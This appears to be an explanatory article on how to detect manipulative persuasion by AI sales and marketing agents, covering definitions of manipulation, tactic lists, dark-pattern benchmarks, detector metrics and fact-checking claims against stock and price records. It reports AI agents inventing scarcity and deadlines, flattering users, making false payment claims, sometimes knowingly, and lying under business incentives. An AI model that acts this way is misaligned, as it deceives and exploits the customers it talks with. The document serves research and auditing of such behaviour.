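# Detecting manipulative persuasion by AI sales and marketing agents

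## How AI sales agents work and what counts as manipulation

An AI sales agent is a computer program that talks with customers to sell or promote something. It runs on a language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Shops, airlines, insurers and hotels put these agents in their websites' chat windows, where the agents answer questions, recommend products and sometimes complete the purchase.

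Much of what these agents write is ordinary selling, which is often useful. For example, a customer who asks about running shoes may want to know that a pair is in stock. Selling becomes a problem when an agent invents a shortage or a deadline, or uses a customer's fear or lack of money to close the sale. A detector is any procedure, usually software, that labels a message or conversation as manipulative or not. Building one requires a definition of manipulation, and researchers have not agreed on one.

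### How a sales agent is put together

Businesses that use sales agents rarely train the model themselves, and instead use one from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. The business, or operator, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and the customer does not see. The system prompt names the company, sets the tone, and may also contain an operator goal, the commercial outcome the agent should pursue. The operator can state this goal in one sentence. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) used a sentence that began "Your objective in this conversation is to get the customer to" and then named the option that the fictional company preferred. Such a sentence influences the agent because developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the customer's messages.

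Each time the customer writes, the operator's software combines the system prompt, the relevant product data, anything the company knows about the customer, and the conversation so far into one text. The model replies based on this text, which is its only source of current facts such as how many hotel rooms are free tonight. If those figures are missing, the model can still write a fluent sentence about availability. Some operators also connect the model to tools so that it can apply a discount, change a booking or take a payment, though a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026) found that many company chatbots still mainly answer questions.

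Unprompted marketing messages, such as phone notifications, are produced in a similar way. Agrawal (2026), in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, reviewed 28 accounts of such systems. Software first picks the customer, the item and the time. A language model then drafts the message, and in some systems a second model ranks several drafts by predicted clicks. One retailer's system chose between appeals to urgency, value, social proof and novelty based on the customer's segment and past responses. Agrawal draws the line between persuasion and manipulation at false scarcity, such as saying "Only 1 left!" when there is plenty of stock.

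An AI sales agent can come to use pressure tactics, meaning pushes to buy that do not rest on the merits of the offer, in several ways. The operator may ask for them in the system prompt. Training can also reward them. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies and then optimise the model for high ratings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this gives the system an incentive to win approval by any means that works, including manipulation. An operator who selects messages by clicks or completed sales creates the same incentive closer to the point of sale. Models also learn from text that contains a great deal of human manipulation, which is often too subtle to filter out, and they can reproduce it without any instruction or reward for selling. For example, a model trained on thousands of hotel listings containing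 "only 2 left" may write the phrase because it usually comes next.

### What each party can see

In this arrangement, four parties have different information. The developer knows how it trained the model but may know little about how a particular shop uses it, especially if the shop has downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines. The operator knows the system prompt, the stock, the prices and the sales figures. The customer sees only the replies. The auditor is anyone outside the business who checks the agent's conduct. Jiang and colleagues describe an auditor who sees the conversation between customer and agent but not the system prompt, such as a platform that hosts many operators' agents, a browser extension on the customer's side, or a consumer-protection body with transcripts from complaints. This is the weakest position an auditor can be in, and a regulator able to demand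 documents would see more. But it is the usual starting point, and from there the auditor, who most needs to know whether two rooms are really left, cannot look it up.

### How many businesses use them

Official statistics measure the use of AI in selling, which is broader than the use of sales agents. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a United States Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 percent. They found that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function, and 52 percent of those, or about 9 percent of all firms, used it in sales and marketing. A good part of this use is presumably staff drafting advertising copy, since writing and editing were the most common uses of generative AI in the same survey.

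The narrower figures available come from less neutral sources or use categories that fit badly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey, found that consumer goods and retail companies use AI agents most often in marketing and sales. Across all industries, 8 percent of respondents were scaling agents in that function, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which reports on the same survey. "Agent" there means any system that plans and carries out several steps of work, whether or not it interacts with customers. Salesforce, which sells such software, told the trade press that about 20 percent of retailers had launched their own shopper agents before the 2025 holidays (Retail TouchPoints, *Record-Breaking Results*). That figure is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's finding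 that only around 14 percent of retail businesses used AI of any kind by May 2026 (Digital Watch, *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*). The most likely explanation is that the Census Bureau counts every shop with an employee, however small, while Salesforce looks mostly at large chains.

Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 websites that use third-party chatbot plugins, many of them for customer service. Gartner found that the use of company chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022, while people with a service problem were about three times as likely to turn to an outside AI tool. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle a transaction. None of these surveys measured how many conversations took place or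 how many were manipulative.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

This invented conversation will serve as a test case. Late one evening, a customer asks a hotel's AI sales agent about a room at $140 a night. The customer says that money is very tight this month and that it might be wiser to wait until payday on Friday. The agent replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. Only two rooms are left at this price, and the price ends tonight. If you pay now, that's one worry you can put behind you." The customer then pays for the room.

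The first statement is a scarcity cue, a claim that little of a product is left. The second is false urgency if the room will cost the same tomorrow. The third addresses the customer's lack of money, which is a vulnerability, a trait or circumstance that makes a customer easier to exploit. The transcript does not show whether the first two statements are true, or what the hotel instructed the agent to do in its system prompt.

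Technical papers on manipulation most readily cite the philosophical account in *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). The paper defines persuasion narrowly as an open appeal to someone's capacity to deliberate, by offering reasons or incentives that the person can weigh and refuse. Offering a discount that really does end tonight would count as persuasion. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative, and deception causes a false belief. Manipulation is hidden influence that works on people's beliefs, desires or emotions without their awareness, or in a way that undermines assumptions they can usually rely on.

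They illustrate the difference between temptation and manipulation with two examples. If friends parade a fine martini in front of someone who has resolved not to drink, and the person gives in, the friends have tempted but not manipulated, because the person could see what they were doing and resist it. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that this person worries about weight and will see them, they have manipulated, even though the person would endorse the result. So manipulation need not leave anyone worse off or involve a falsehood. Nearly all deception is manipulation on this account, but a true fact can also manipulate if it is chosen and timed to play on a known weakness.

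If the hotel has forty empty rooms, the agent has manipulated the customer by deceiving them about their options, even though the customer knew it was selling. If two rooms are left and the price does rise at midnight, whether the agent manipulated the customer depends on the remark about worry and on whether a customer in that state can recognize its purpose.

Not everyone accepts that manipulation must be hidden. The philosopher Anne Barnhill counts a blatant guilt trip as manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that a person who recognises a guilt trip but gives in to it has either been coerced, if they could not resist, or acted for bad reasons, if they could. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too hard to pin down. He asks whether a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues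 reply that it is enough that people can roughly guess why the pictures are there. That is reasonable for cigarettes, but most shoppers can also roughly guess why a seller announces that only a few rooms are left. The definition would then awkwardly exclude a customer who sees through the trick, is frightened anyway and pays.

On this account, manipulation is a "success concept", meaning that it has happened only if the influence actually affected the decision. A transcript seldom settles that, since the hotel's customer might have paid regardless. The account therefore turns to manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A detector that reads conversations can at best find these practices. They are typically hidden, exploit vulnerabilities and target particular people, though strictly only the hiding is required. A companion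 article by the same authors, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), makes exploiting vulnerabilities part of the definition of manipulation. More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. These differences change what evidence a detector should look for.

Carroll and colleagues analyze the concept of manipulation as it applies to AI systems. They identify four elements in earlier definitions and question whether each is necessary. They call these elements axes and treat them as matters of degree.

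A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase its reward in training. To check for one formally, one can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward through the person's beliefs or feelings. If the hotel had trained its agent on completed bookings, the path would run from the agent's reply, through the customer's worry, to the payment. But a system may never learn to use such a path, and a system without an incentive could still produce a manipulative sentence by accident.

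In their usage, a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective, whether or not it has an inner life. One proposed check is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence. If the hotel's agent met a rich and relaxed customer and replaced the line about worry with flattery, that would be evidence of planning. An auditor with a single transcript cannot run this check. But if the definition left out intent, a system that produced one harmful sentence by accident would count as a manipulator. Susser and colleagues require intention, while the philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, requires only an aim and recklessness about how to reach it.

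Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour or beliefs. It is the only element that Carroll and colleagues think is likely to be required for manipulation, though they don't specify how much must be hidden. A customer might not know how the agent chooses its words, how the developer trained it, or even that a machine is writing.

Finally, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. The hotel's price may have jumped the next morning as the agent said it would, saving the customer $60, or the payment may have emptied an account that had to cover the rent. Someone has to choose what to compare the outcome with and decide what counts as better off, and in realistic cases people will disagree about both.

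### How researchers score a detector

Suppose 10 of 100 conversations are manipulative. The base rate, the share of conversations that are manipulative, is then 10 percent. A detector flags 12 conversations and is right about 8 of them. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. Its recall, the share of manipulative conversations it catches, is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all conversations it labels correctly, is 94 percent, because it caught 8 manipulative conversations and left 86 ordinary ones unflagged. Accuracy can mislead when the base rate is this low, because a detector that never flags anything would still score 90 percent.

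Precision also falls sharply when manipulation is rare. If the same detector checks 1,000 conversations, 10 of them manipulative, it still catches 8. But if it misjudges ordinary conversations at the same rate as before (4 in 90), it also raises 44 false alarms, and precision drops to about 15 percent. Either someone has to review those 44 conversations or a business has to defend them.

Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often summarise the scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. For example, if two manipulative conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the manipulative conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about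 83 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent on average. AUROC does not depend on the base rate of manipulation, so a detector with a high AUROC can still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

Differences between percentages are in percentage points. A rise from 10 to 15 percent is 5 points, although it is also a relative increase of 50 percent.

All of these scores presuppose that someone knows the right labels, which usually come from human annotators. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

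$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each flag 20 of 100 conversations and give the same label to 88, their raw agreement is 88 percent. But two people flagging 20 percent at random would agree 68 percent of the time, so kappa is 0.20 divided by 0.32, or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When two annotators labelled 300 replies for Jiang and colleagues, their kappa was 0.90 for whether a reply pushed the company's preferred option, but only 0.69 for whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed.

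## The view that manipulation is a set of recognisable tactics

On this view, an agent manipulates when it uses one of a known set of pressure tactics, such as inventing a shortage, shaming a customer who hesitates or posing as an expert. A detector then has to find those tactics in the text. Annotators can agree on a label only if they know what to look for, and a list of tactics is the simplest guide to give them.

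### The case for a list

Sellers tend to use the same tactics. The social psychologist Robert Cialdini spent nearly three years among professional persuaders, partly by answering advertisements for sales trainees and learning what the companies taught. His book *Influence* (1984) sorts their techniques into six principles. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), stick to what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency), copy others (social proof), agree with people they like (liking), defer to experts (authority) and want what is running out (scarcity). He later added a seventh, unity, which is people's tendency to be influenced by those who share their identity. If this short list covers both encyclopedia salesmen and charity fundraisers, it should also cover much of what a language model does when it sells, because the model learned to sell from text written by people.

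Researchers can also teach named tactics to annotators. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a tool that warns people about dark patterns, which are interface or dialogue designs that lead people to choices they would not otherwise make. They had a language model help 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation, and instructed it to use a particular dark pattern at fixed points. The two lead authors then labelled 150 randomly chosen replies without seeing the script. They agreed on whether a dark pattern was present (kappa 0.78) and on which one it was (0.77), and each flagged only 2 of the 99 replies scripted as neutral.

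The coders had an easy task because they had designed the study and the model was producing textbook examples on request, so there were probably few borderline cases. The participants did much worse. They could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80 percent of them never flagged a dark pattern, and the median rate was zero even in the groups that had just read the definitions. Some may have noticed the tactics and not bothered to flag them. Still, the tactics seem to be much easier to recognise for a coder with definitions in hand than for someone busy planning a holiday. This is a reason to want software that looks for them.

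Coders can count the tactics they recognise, and these counts let a regulator compare one company with another. A 2019 crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites, for example, found dark patterns in the thousands.

An auditor can also check for listed tactics using only the transcript. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the fullest argument for this approach in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They separate outcome harms, which come from what a person ends up doing, from process harms, which come from how the system persuaded them. Outcomes are hard to judge from outside because the same advice can affect people differently. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. But there is wide agreement that bypassing someone's judgment is wrong whatever the outcome, and a developer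 can look for ways a system might do this before anyone is hurt.

### Where the lists come from

Cialdini's principles describe influence in general, honest or not. So do the ten strategies in *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). Its dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 typed conversations in which one paid online worker tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Four research assistants separately labelled ten conversations sentence by sentence, discussed their disagreements and revised the labelling scheme. They then practised on five more until Krippendorff's alpha, a counterpart of kappa for more than two annotators, passed 0.70 for every category.

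In the 300 labelled conversations, 2,576 of the persuaders' 4,313 sentences used one of the strategies. The most common, with 779 sentences, was the credibility appeal, such as a link to the charity's website. Others were logical and emotional appeals, personal stories, offering to donate first as an example, and foot-in-the-door, which means starting with a small request. Scarcity and deadlines are missing, presumably because a charity's need for money is ongoing. The only strategy associated with a significantly higher chance of donating was giving plain information about how to donate. That may be because people who already meant to give were the ones who asked how.

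Research on dark patterns began with websites and apps, and by 2022 it had produced too many lists of these patterns to use easily. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) merged ten of the lists in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*. Five came from academics and practitioners and five from regulators, including the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission. The team listed all 245 entries (262 after two of the lists changed), traced who had borrowed from whom, grouped the duplicates and asked a community of researchers, lawyers and regulators to comment on draft definitions.

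Gray and colleagues' classification has 65 types of tactic on three levels, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 64. The top level has five broad strategies: obstruction, sneaking, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. The second level has 25 angles of attack, and the third has 35 specific executions, such as a countdown timer that resets itself. Gray and colleagues expect that software or a trained person can detect most of these executions. Sales pressure falls mainly under social engineering, which includes urgency, scarcity, social proof and shaming.

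El-Sayed and colleagues built their list for systems that generate text. They reviewed the research literature, held workshops with academics from fields including philosophy, linguistics and economics, and kept only mechanisms with a clear link to persuasion. Six remained, each with several features that a model might show:

- trust and rapport, which includes flattery;
- anthropomorphism, or seeming human;
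- personalisation;
- deception and lack of transparency, which includes false authority;
- manipulative strategies, such as pressure to conform, guilt, fearmongering and threats;
- alteration of the choice environment, for example by leaving out relevant facts.

They rank deception and manipulative strategies as the most likely to cause harm and personalisation as the least likely, because fitting a sound argument to its audience does not damage anyone's judgment. They call the list a starting point and say the ranking is not an exact science.

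The best-known test of language models for dark patterns is DarkBench. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote example prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour and had language models produce more, 660 in all. They put these to 14 models and used three LLM judges, language models asked to label another model's output, to mark the answers. On average the models showed the behaviour in question 48 percent of the time. The rates by category were:

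- sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it), 79 percent;
- user retention (cultivating a false friendship), 77 percent;
- harmful generation, 55 percent;
- anthropomorphization, 35 percent;
- brand bias (favouring the developer's own products), 29 percent;
- sycophancy (dishonestly reinforcing the user's views), 13 percent.

Individual models ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were meant to provoke, so the 48 percent figure measures how often the provocations succeeded and is little evidence of what happens in ordinary conversations. The judges were not entirely neutral, since Google's Gemini model rated its own family more leniently on brand bias than the other two judges did.

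These scores are historical, since the models date from 2024 or earlier. *DarkBench+*, a 2026 follow-up by Liu, Jing and colleagues, tested nearly 40 models, most of them from 2025, using 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English across ten categories. The average rate was about 28 percent in Chinese and 29 percent in English. User retention was still at 75 percent in English, while anthropomorphization had dropped to 2 percent. Newer models may well behave better, but the prompts, categories and judges also changed, so the difference between 48 and 29 percent does not measure progress. Developers have since replaced most of the models in *DarkBench+* as well.

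The new category closest to selling is asymmetry abuse, in which a model exploits a user's admitted ignorance to recommend something that benefits its developer or a third party. It appeared in 17.8 percent of answers.

### The tactics side by side

The table shows where seven sales tactics fall in the five lists. Three of the example lines come from the hotel conversation, and the rest are invented. "Near" marks the closest category where none fits exactly, and a dash means the list has nothing similar.

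| Tactic and example line | Cialdini | Wang and colleagues | Gray and colleagues | El-Sayed and colleagues | Kran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity: "Only two rooms are left at this price." | Scarcity | – | Scarcity and popularity claims; low stock | Near: framing as a loss | – |
| Urgency: "The price ends tonight." | Scarcity | – | Urgency | Near: framing as a loss | – |
| Social proof: "Most families that week take the larger room." | Social proof | Near: self-modeling | Social proof | Social conformity pressure | – |
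| False authority: "As a travel-safety expert, I'd take the insurance." | Authority | Near: credibility appeal | Near: endorsements | Fake expertise | Near: anthropomorphization |
| Flattery: "You have an eye for quality, so you'd love the suite." | Liking | – | Near: emotional manipulation | Praise and flattery | Near: user retention |
| Shaming: "You can skip the cover if $12 matters more than your children." | – | Emotion appeal (guilt) | Confirmshaming | Stimulation of negative emotions | – |
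| Emotional relief: "Pay now and that's one worry behind you." | – | Near: emotion appeal | Emotional manipulation | Near: illusions of reward | – |

The last column has the most dashes. Kran and colleagues derived their categories mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, which gain when users stay. They acknowledge that models in other products may show other patterns, and they could not test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots. A model could therefore score perfectly on DarkBench and still invent a deadline in every sales conversation. None of the ten main categories in DarkBench+ covers scarcity or urgency either. An auditor of sales agents would do better to start from Gray's list, although Gray and colleagues did not write it for conversations.

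### Problems with the lists

"Only two rooms are left" is useful information if it is true. Cialdini likewise accepted human sellers who fairly report the evidence people rely on, and objected to those who fake it. A list of manipulative tactics has to account for this distinction, and both ways of doing so are awkward.

Gray and colleagues mostly make falsity part of the definition. A low-stock message counts as a dark pattern when a site says that stock is limited "even though that claim is misleading or false". This definition spares honest sellers, but an auditor who has only a transcript can't apply it. The alternative is to define the tactic by its wording or its psychological effect. El-Sayed and colleagues count an output as manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Under that definition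 a true statement can be manipulative, but the annotator has to judge at what point a true message about stock becomes exploitative. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and also shames the client's body.

The problem is smaller for lies that an agent tells about itself. If a language model says that it stayed at the hotel last summer, or that it is a doctor, the claim is false whatever the booking system shows. Lists work best for these lies and much less well for claims of scarcity or urgency, which are about the world.

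The categories also overlap. The FTC files low-stock messages under scarcity, the European Commission files them under urgency, and Gray and colleagues file them under social proof, reasoning that low stock suggests other people want the product. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, avoids choosing between urgency and scarcity by merging them into one category. The same name can also refer to different tactics. In DarkBench, sneaking means distorting a user's text, while in Gray's ontology it means hiding costs or slipping items into a shopping basket. For Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who took their categories from DarkBench, it means bringing up a topic that the user never raised as if it followed naturally. Counts of "sneaking" from these studies therefore can't be compared.

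A single sentence can fit more than one category. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on their labelled conversations, and it chose the right label for about 75 percent of sentences. They discuss the sentence "Even five cents can help save children's life," which belongs to two categories because it makes a small first request and also gives a reason. A scheme that allows only one label will count some such sentences as errors, however good the classifier is.

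In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty among people. They had language models write conversations in which a chatbot used one of seven tactics, such as guilt-tripping, peer pressure or gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality). Annotators usually spotted the intended tactic (in 61 percent of cases for emotional blackmail and 92 percent for gaslighting), but they often ticked several others too. When three annotators rated the same 100 conversations, they agreed fairly well on whether the chatbot was manipulative (alpha 0.61). They agreed less on individual tactics, from 0.59 for peer pressure down to 0.17 for negging (undermining someone with backhanded remarks).

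Part of that drop is a statistical artefact, because alpha tends to be low when a label is rare. Agreement on emotional blackmail is 0.24 by alpha but 0.76 by Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rarity. But agreement on gaslighting and guilt-tripping was low on both measures. This is a problem for the view that manipulation is just a set of recognisable tactics. If people detected manipulation by first identifying the tactic, they should not be surer that something is manipulative than they are of which tactic it uses.

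Lists of tactics written for screens also fit conversations poorly. Gray and colleagues define each specific execution of a tactic by the interface element it alters, such as a timer, a button or a preselected box. A chat has few such elements. Confirmshaming, for example, typically makes the customer click a button that says something like "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price." An agent can get the same effect by asking a disappointed question two messages after the customer declines, without any single message looking manipulative.

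Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that the older patterns are mostly fixed parts of a page, while a chatbot can write new ones in response to what the user has just said and mix them with real help. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) lists eleven types of pattern for language models, in five groups. They include simulated authority, padding the conversation with needless questions, and working out a user's beliefs over a long exchange. These types fit chat better than the older ones, but several appear only across many turns, so a detector that reads one message at a time would miss them.

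### A screen followed by a second test

Defenders of lists can accept most of this. They can say that a list is only meant to flag conversations for a closer look, and that a second test is needed to establish whether the agent manipulated anyone. That test might involve checking the stock records, the customer's circumstances or the operator's instructions.

Overlapping categories then matter much less, because a low-stock message gets further review whether it is labelled as scarcity, urgency or social proof. Gray and colleagues also designed their ontology so that researchers can add new tactics under existing angles of attack, which are general enough to apply to speech.

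Suppose that 10 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and that a list of tactics flags 200 conversations, including 9 of the 10. The auditor then investigates 200 conversations instead of 1,000. But even a perfect second test can find only 9 of the manipulative ones, because nobody examines the other 800 conversations. A list used for screening should therefore be broad, since false alarms do less harm at this stage than missed cases. The list is also likely to miss more cases over time. An operator who knows the list can tell the agent to avoid the listed phrases, and an agent trained on completed sales and penalised for those phrases may learn to apply pressure with different wording.

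If a second test decides whether a tactic is manipulative, as this reply implies, then the tactic is only evidence of manipulation. The list of tactics is still useful in practice, but manipulation has to be defined some other way.

In the hotel agent's reply, an annotator using Gray's list would mark a possible low-stock message (two rooms left), possible urgency (the price ends tonight) and perhaps emotional manipulation (pay now and put a worry behind you). An annotator using DarkBench's categories would probably mark none of these. They would most likely mark the opening words, "I'm sorry to hear that", because Poonsiriwong and colleagues count a claim to feeling as anthropomorphization, even though this is the most innocent sentence in the reply.

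A mechanical rule does no better. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes a detector for web pages that flags a block of text if it meets two conditions. A trained classifier must put the probability of deceptive language at 0.75 or more, and the text must either be strongly negative in tone or contain at least two time-pressure words per 20 words. The agent's reply has 30 words. If "tonight" and "now" are the only time-pressure words, it has 1.3 per 20 and does not meet the urgency condition. If "ends" also counts, it has exactly 2 and does. A helpful message such as "Check-in ends tonight at eleven, so it is best to leave now" easily meets the urgency condition, so whether it is flagged depends on the classifier's score.

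The annotators and the rule would give the same answer even if the hotel had forty empty rooms. The list gives the auditor two claims to check, one about the number of rooms and one about tomorrow's price, and a remark about worry that no booking record can confirm or refute.

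## The view that manipulation is a false claim that can be checked

An agent can say "only two rooms are left" whether the hotel has two free rooms or forty, so on this view a detector should check the agent's factual claims against records and ignore its tone.

Such a detector produces evidence that is hard to dispute. An operator can deny that a reply was pushy, but not that the booking system showed forty available rooms when the agent wrote it. The law also treats falsehood as a central case. European Union law bans false limited-time claims outright, and the United States test for deception is whether a claim is likely to mislead.

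### Checking a conversation step by step

The checker, a person or a language model, first lists each factual claim in the transcript separately. "Only two rooms are left at this price, and the price ends tonight" contains one claim about stock and one about a deadline. Questions can contain claims too. "Shall I hold one of the last two rooms?" implies that only two are left. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a checking program built on GPT-5.2 split customer-support replies in this way. It examined 8,680 claims and 530 questions, and some of the questions rested on unsupported assumptions about the customer.

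The checker then checks each claim against a record: stock claims against inventory, deadlines against the price schedule, discounts against the price history, statements such as "twelve people are looking at this" against the visitor log, and quoted reviews against the file of reviews from real buyers.

The record must also date from the time the claim was made. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, checked 2,583 emails that AI agents sent one another while running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. A language model extracted the claims, and fixed code compared them with the simulation's log. The researchers left out claims about an agent's cash balance during the day, because the balance kept changing and the code flagged too many honest statements as false. An auditor who compares a late-evening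 message with the next morning's room count risks the same error.

Finally, the checker marks each claim as supported, contradicted or uncheckable. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes a system for maintaining support documentation, uses three equivalent labels. If the reference answer does not address a claim, the system must label it "unverifiable", never "correct". Without that rule, an operator could pass the check by keeping no records.

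The table applies the procedure to the hotel agent's reply, sent at 10:40 p.m., under three invented states of the records.

| Claim | Forty rooms free at $140, price fixed all month | Two rooms free, price rises to $165 at midnight | No records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two rooms are left at this price | Contradicted | Supported | Uncheckable |
| The price ends tonight | Contradicted | Supported | Uncheckable |
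| Paying now puts one worry behind you | Uncheckable | Uncheckable | Uncheckable |

A price history showing $140 every night since spring would make the deadline suspicious but would not disprove it, because the hotel might have planned to raise the price. The schedule stored in the booking system at 10:40 would show whether it had.

Extraction seems to be the weakest step. Li and colleagues repeated their procedure with models from two other developers and looked at the disagreements over flagged emails. In 339 of 472 cases, one model had not extracted a claim that could be checked. The code gave different results for comparable claims in only 2 cases. The procedure can't detect a false claim that the model doesn't extract, so it tends to undercount false claims.

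Vague claims are easier to miss because a phrase like "rooms are going fast" contains no number to check. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents wrote sales descriptions for software tools, and a judge model counted the unsupported claims but ignored blanket ones such as "complete product data". This omission mattered little in that study because blanket claims became rarer under four of the five seller models. But an operator who knows that auditors check numbers has a reason to leave numbers out.

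### Fake timers on shopping websites

This method is older than AI sales agents. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a crawler that imitated a shopper by opening product pages, filling a basket and going to the checkout. It covered about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 shopping websites. Software grouped similar pieces of text from these pages, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, about 11 percent of those visited. The instances fell into seven categories: sneaking, urgency, misdirection, social proof, scarcity, obstruction and forced action. The most common of the 15 types within these categories were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about other customers' activity (313).

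To find out which messages were false, the team sent the crawler back every four hours for five days. They joined the screenshots of each timer into a video and called the timer deceptive if the offer survived the deadline, whether or not the clock had reset. By this test, 157 timers, or 40 percent, were deceptive. For stock messages and activity notices, they also examined how the site produced the text. They showed that 17 stock messages were false: 16 lowered the stock figure on a fixed schedule regardless of sales, and one displayed a random number each time the page loaded. They also found 29 deceptive activity notices, many of them also randomly generated.

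Fewer than 3 percent of the stock messages proved false, but the true share may be higher. The team excluded every site whose stock figure stayed the same between visits, reasoning that such figures were unlikely to be deceptive. A site that always displayed "only 2 left" would therefore not have been flagged, and the study doesn't establish that the other 615 stock messages were true. The team also skipped activity notices generated on a site's own server, where outsiders can't see the code.

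Many shops had bought their activity notices from other companies. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 such suppliers, two of which openly advertised the ability to deceive. One of the two had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it" about generating fictitious orders.

Later researchers used the texts without the checks. Yada, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Dark patterns in e-commerce*, took 1,178 dark-pattern texts from the collection, added the same number of ordinary texts from the same websites, and trained classifiers to separate them. The best classifier, based on the early language model RoBERTa, was right 97.5 percent of the time. Methods that only counted words reached 95 to 96 percent, which suggests the task was easy. The ordinary texts included phrases such as "International Shipping Policy".

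The dataset labelled "In Stock only 3 left" as a dark pattern whether or not three were left. When the team gathered ordinary texts, they removed any that matched a known dark pattern when numbers were ignored, so an honest low-stock message was unlikely to be included. The original data had a column recording whether each instance was deceptive, but the classifiers learned only to separate dark patterns from everything else. These models are long out of date, but a newer one trained on the same labels would also learn to recognise tactics such as claims of scarcity, whether or not the claims were true.

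### When a model writes each message

Unlike a banner, which any visitor to a page can see, a sales agent's claim appears in a reply to one customer, so a crawler has to hold a conversation to find it. The agent may mention a shortage only when a customer hesitates, as the hotel's customer did. Two testers who ask the same question can also get different answers, because a model's wording is usually partly random.

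The source of a false claim is also harder to trace. A random-number generator in a page's code leaves little doubt about what the shop is doing, but a model can invent a claim that nobody wrote. In an example from *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), the original model's sales pitch for a case did not mention the material. After one kind of further training, the pitch praised "high-quality materials", and after another it specified silicone, which was not in the product description. Agrawal warns that models writing marketing messages can invent discounts or stock claims even when the software has given them the correct data.

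Li and colleagues found something similar. Their agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which the sender could have checked in its bank ledger. In 73 percent of these cases, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. The summaries of the agents' reasoning rarely confirmed an intention to mislead. They did so for 0 of 131 emails with false claims according to one judge model, and for 5 of 105 according to another. These counts are minimums, because the summaries can omit an intention. However, the reasoning behind 69 emails that had passed the earlier checks did show knowing misrepresentation. Checking facts therefore catches many unintentional errors and misses some attempts to deceive.

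One way to separate lying from ignorance is to first check what the model knows. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents 112 customer-service cases, such as a customer who is owed a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The researchers continue only if it answers correctly. They then give it a business reason to refuse and count any false denial as a lie. An LLM judge must quote the false statement exactly, and code confirms that the quotation appears in the transcript. The initial question does not cover invented fees or deadlines, so the researchers compare the results for these with conversations in which the agent has no such incentive.

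The distinction does not matter to a customer who paid for a room because of a false claim that rooms were scarce, but it affects the remedy, because better data will not fix an agent that already has the correct information.

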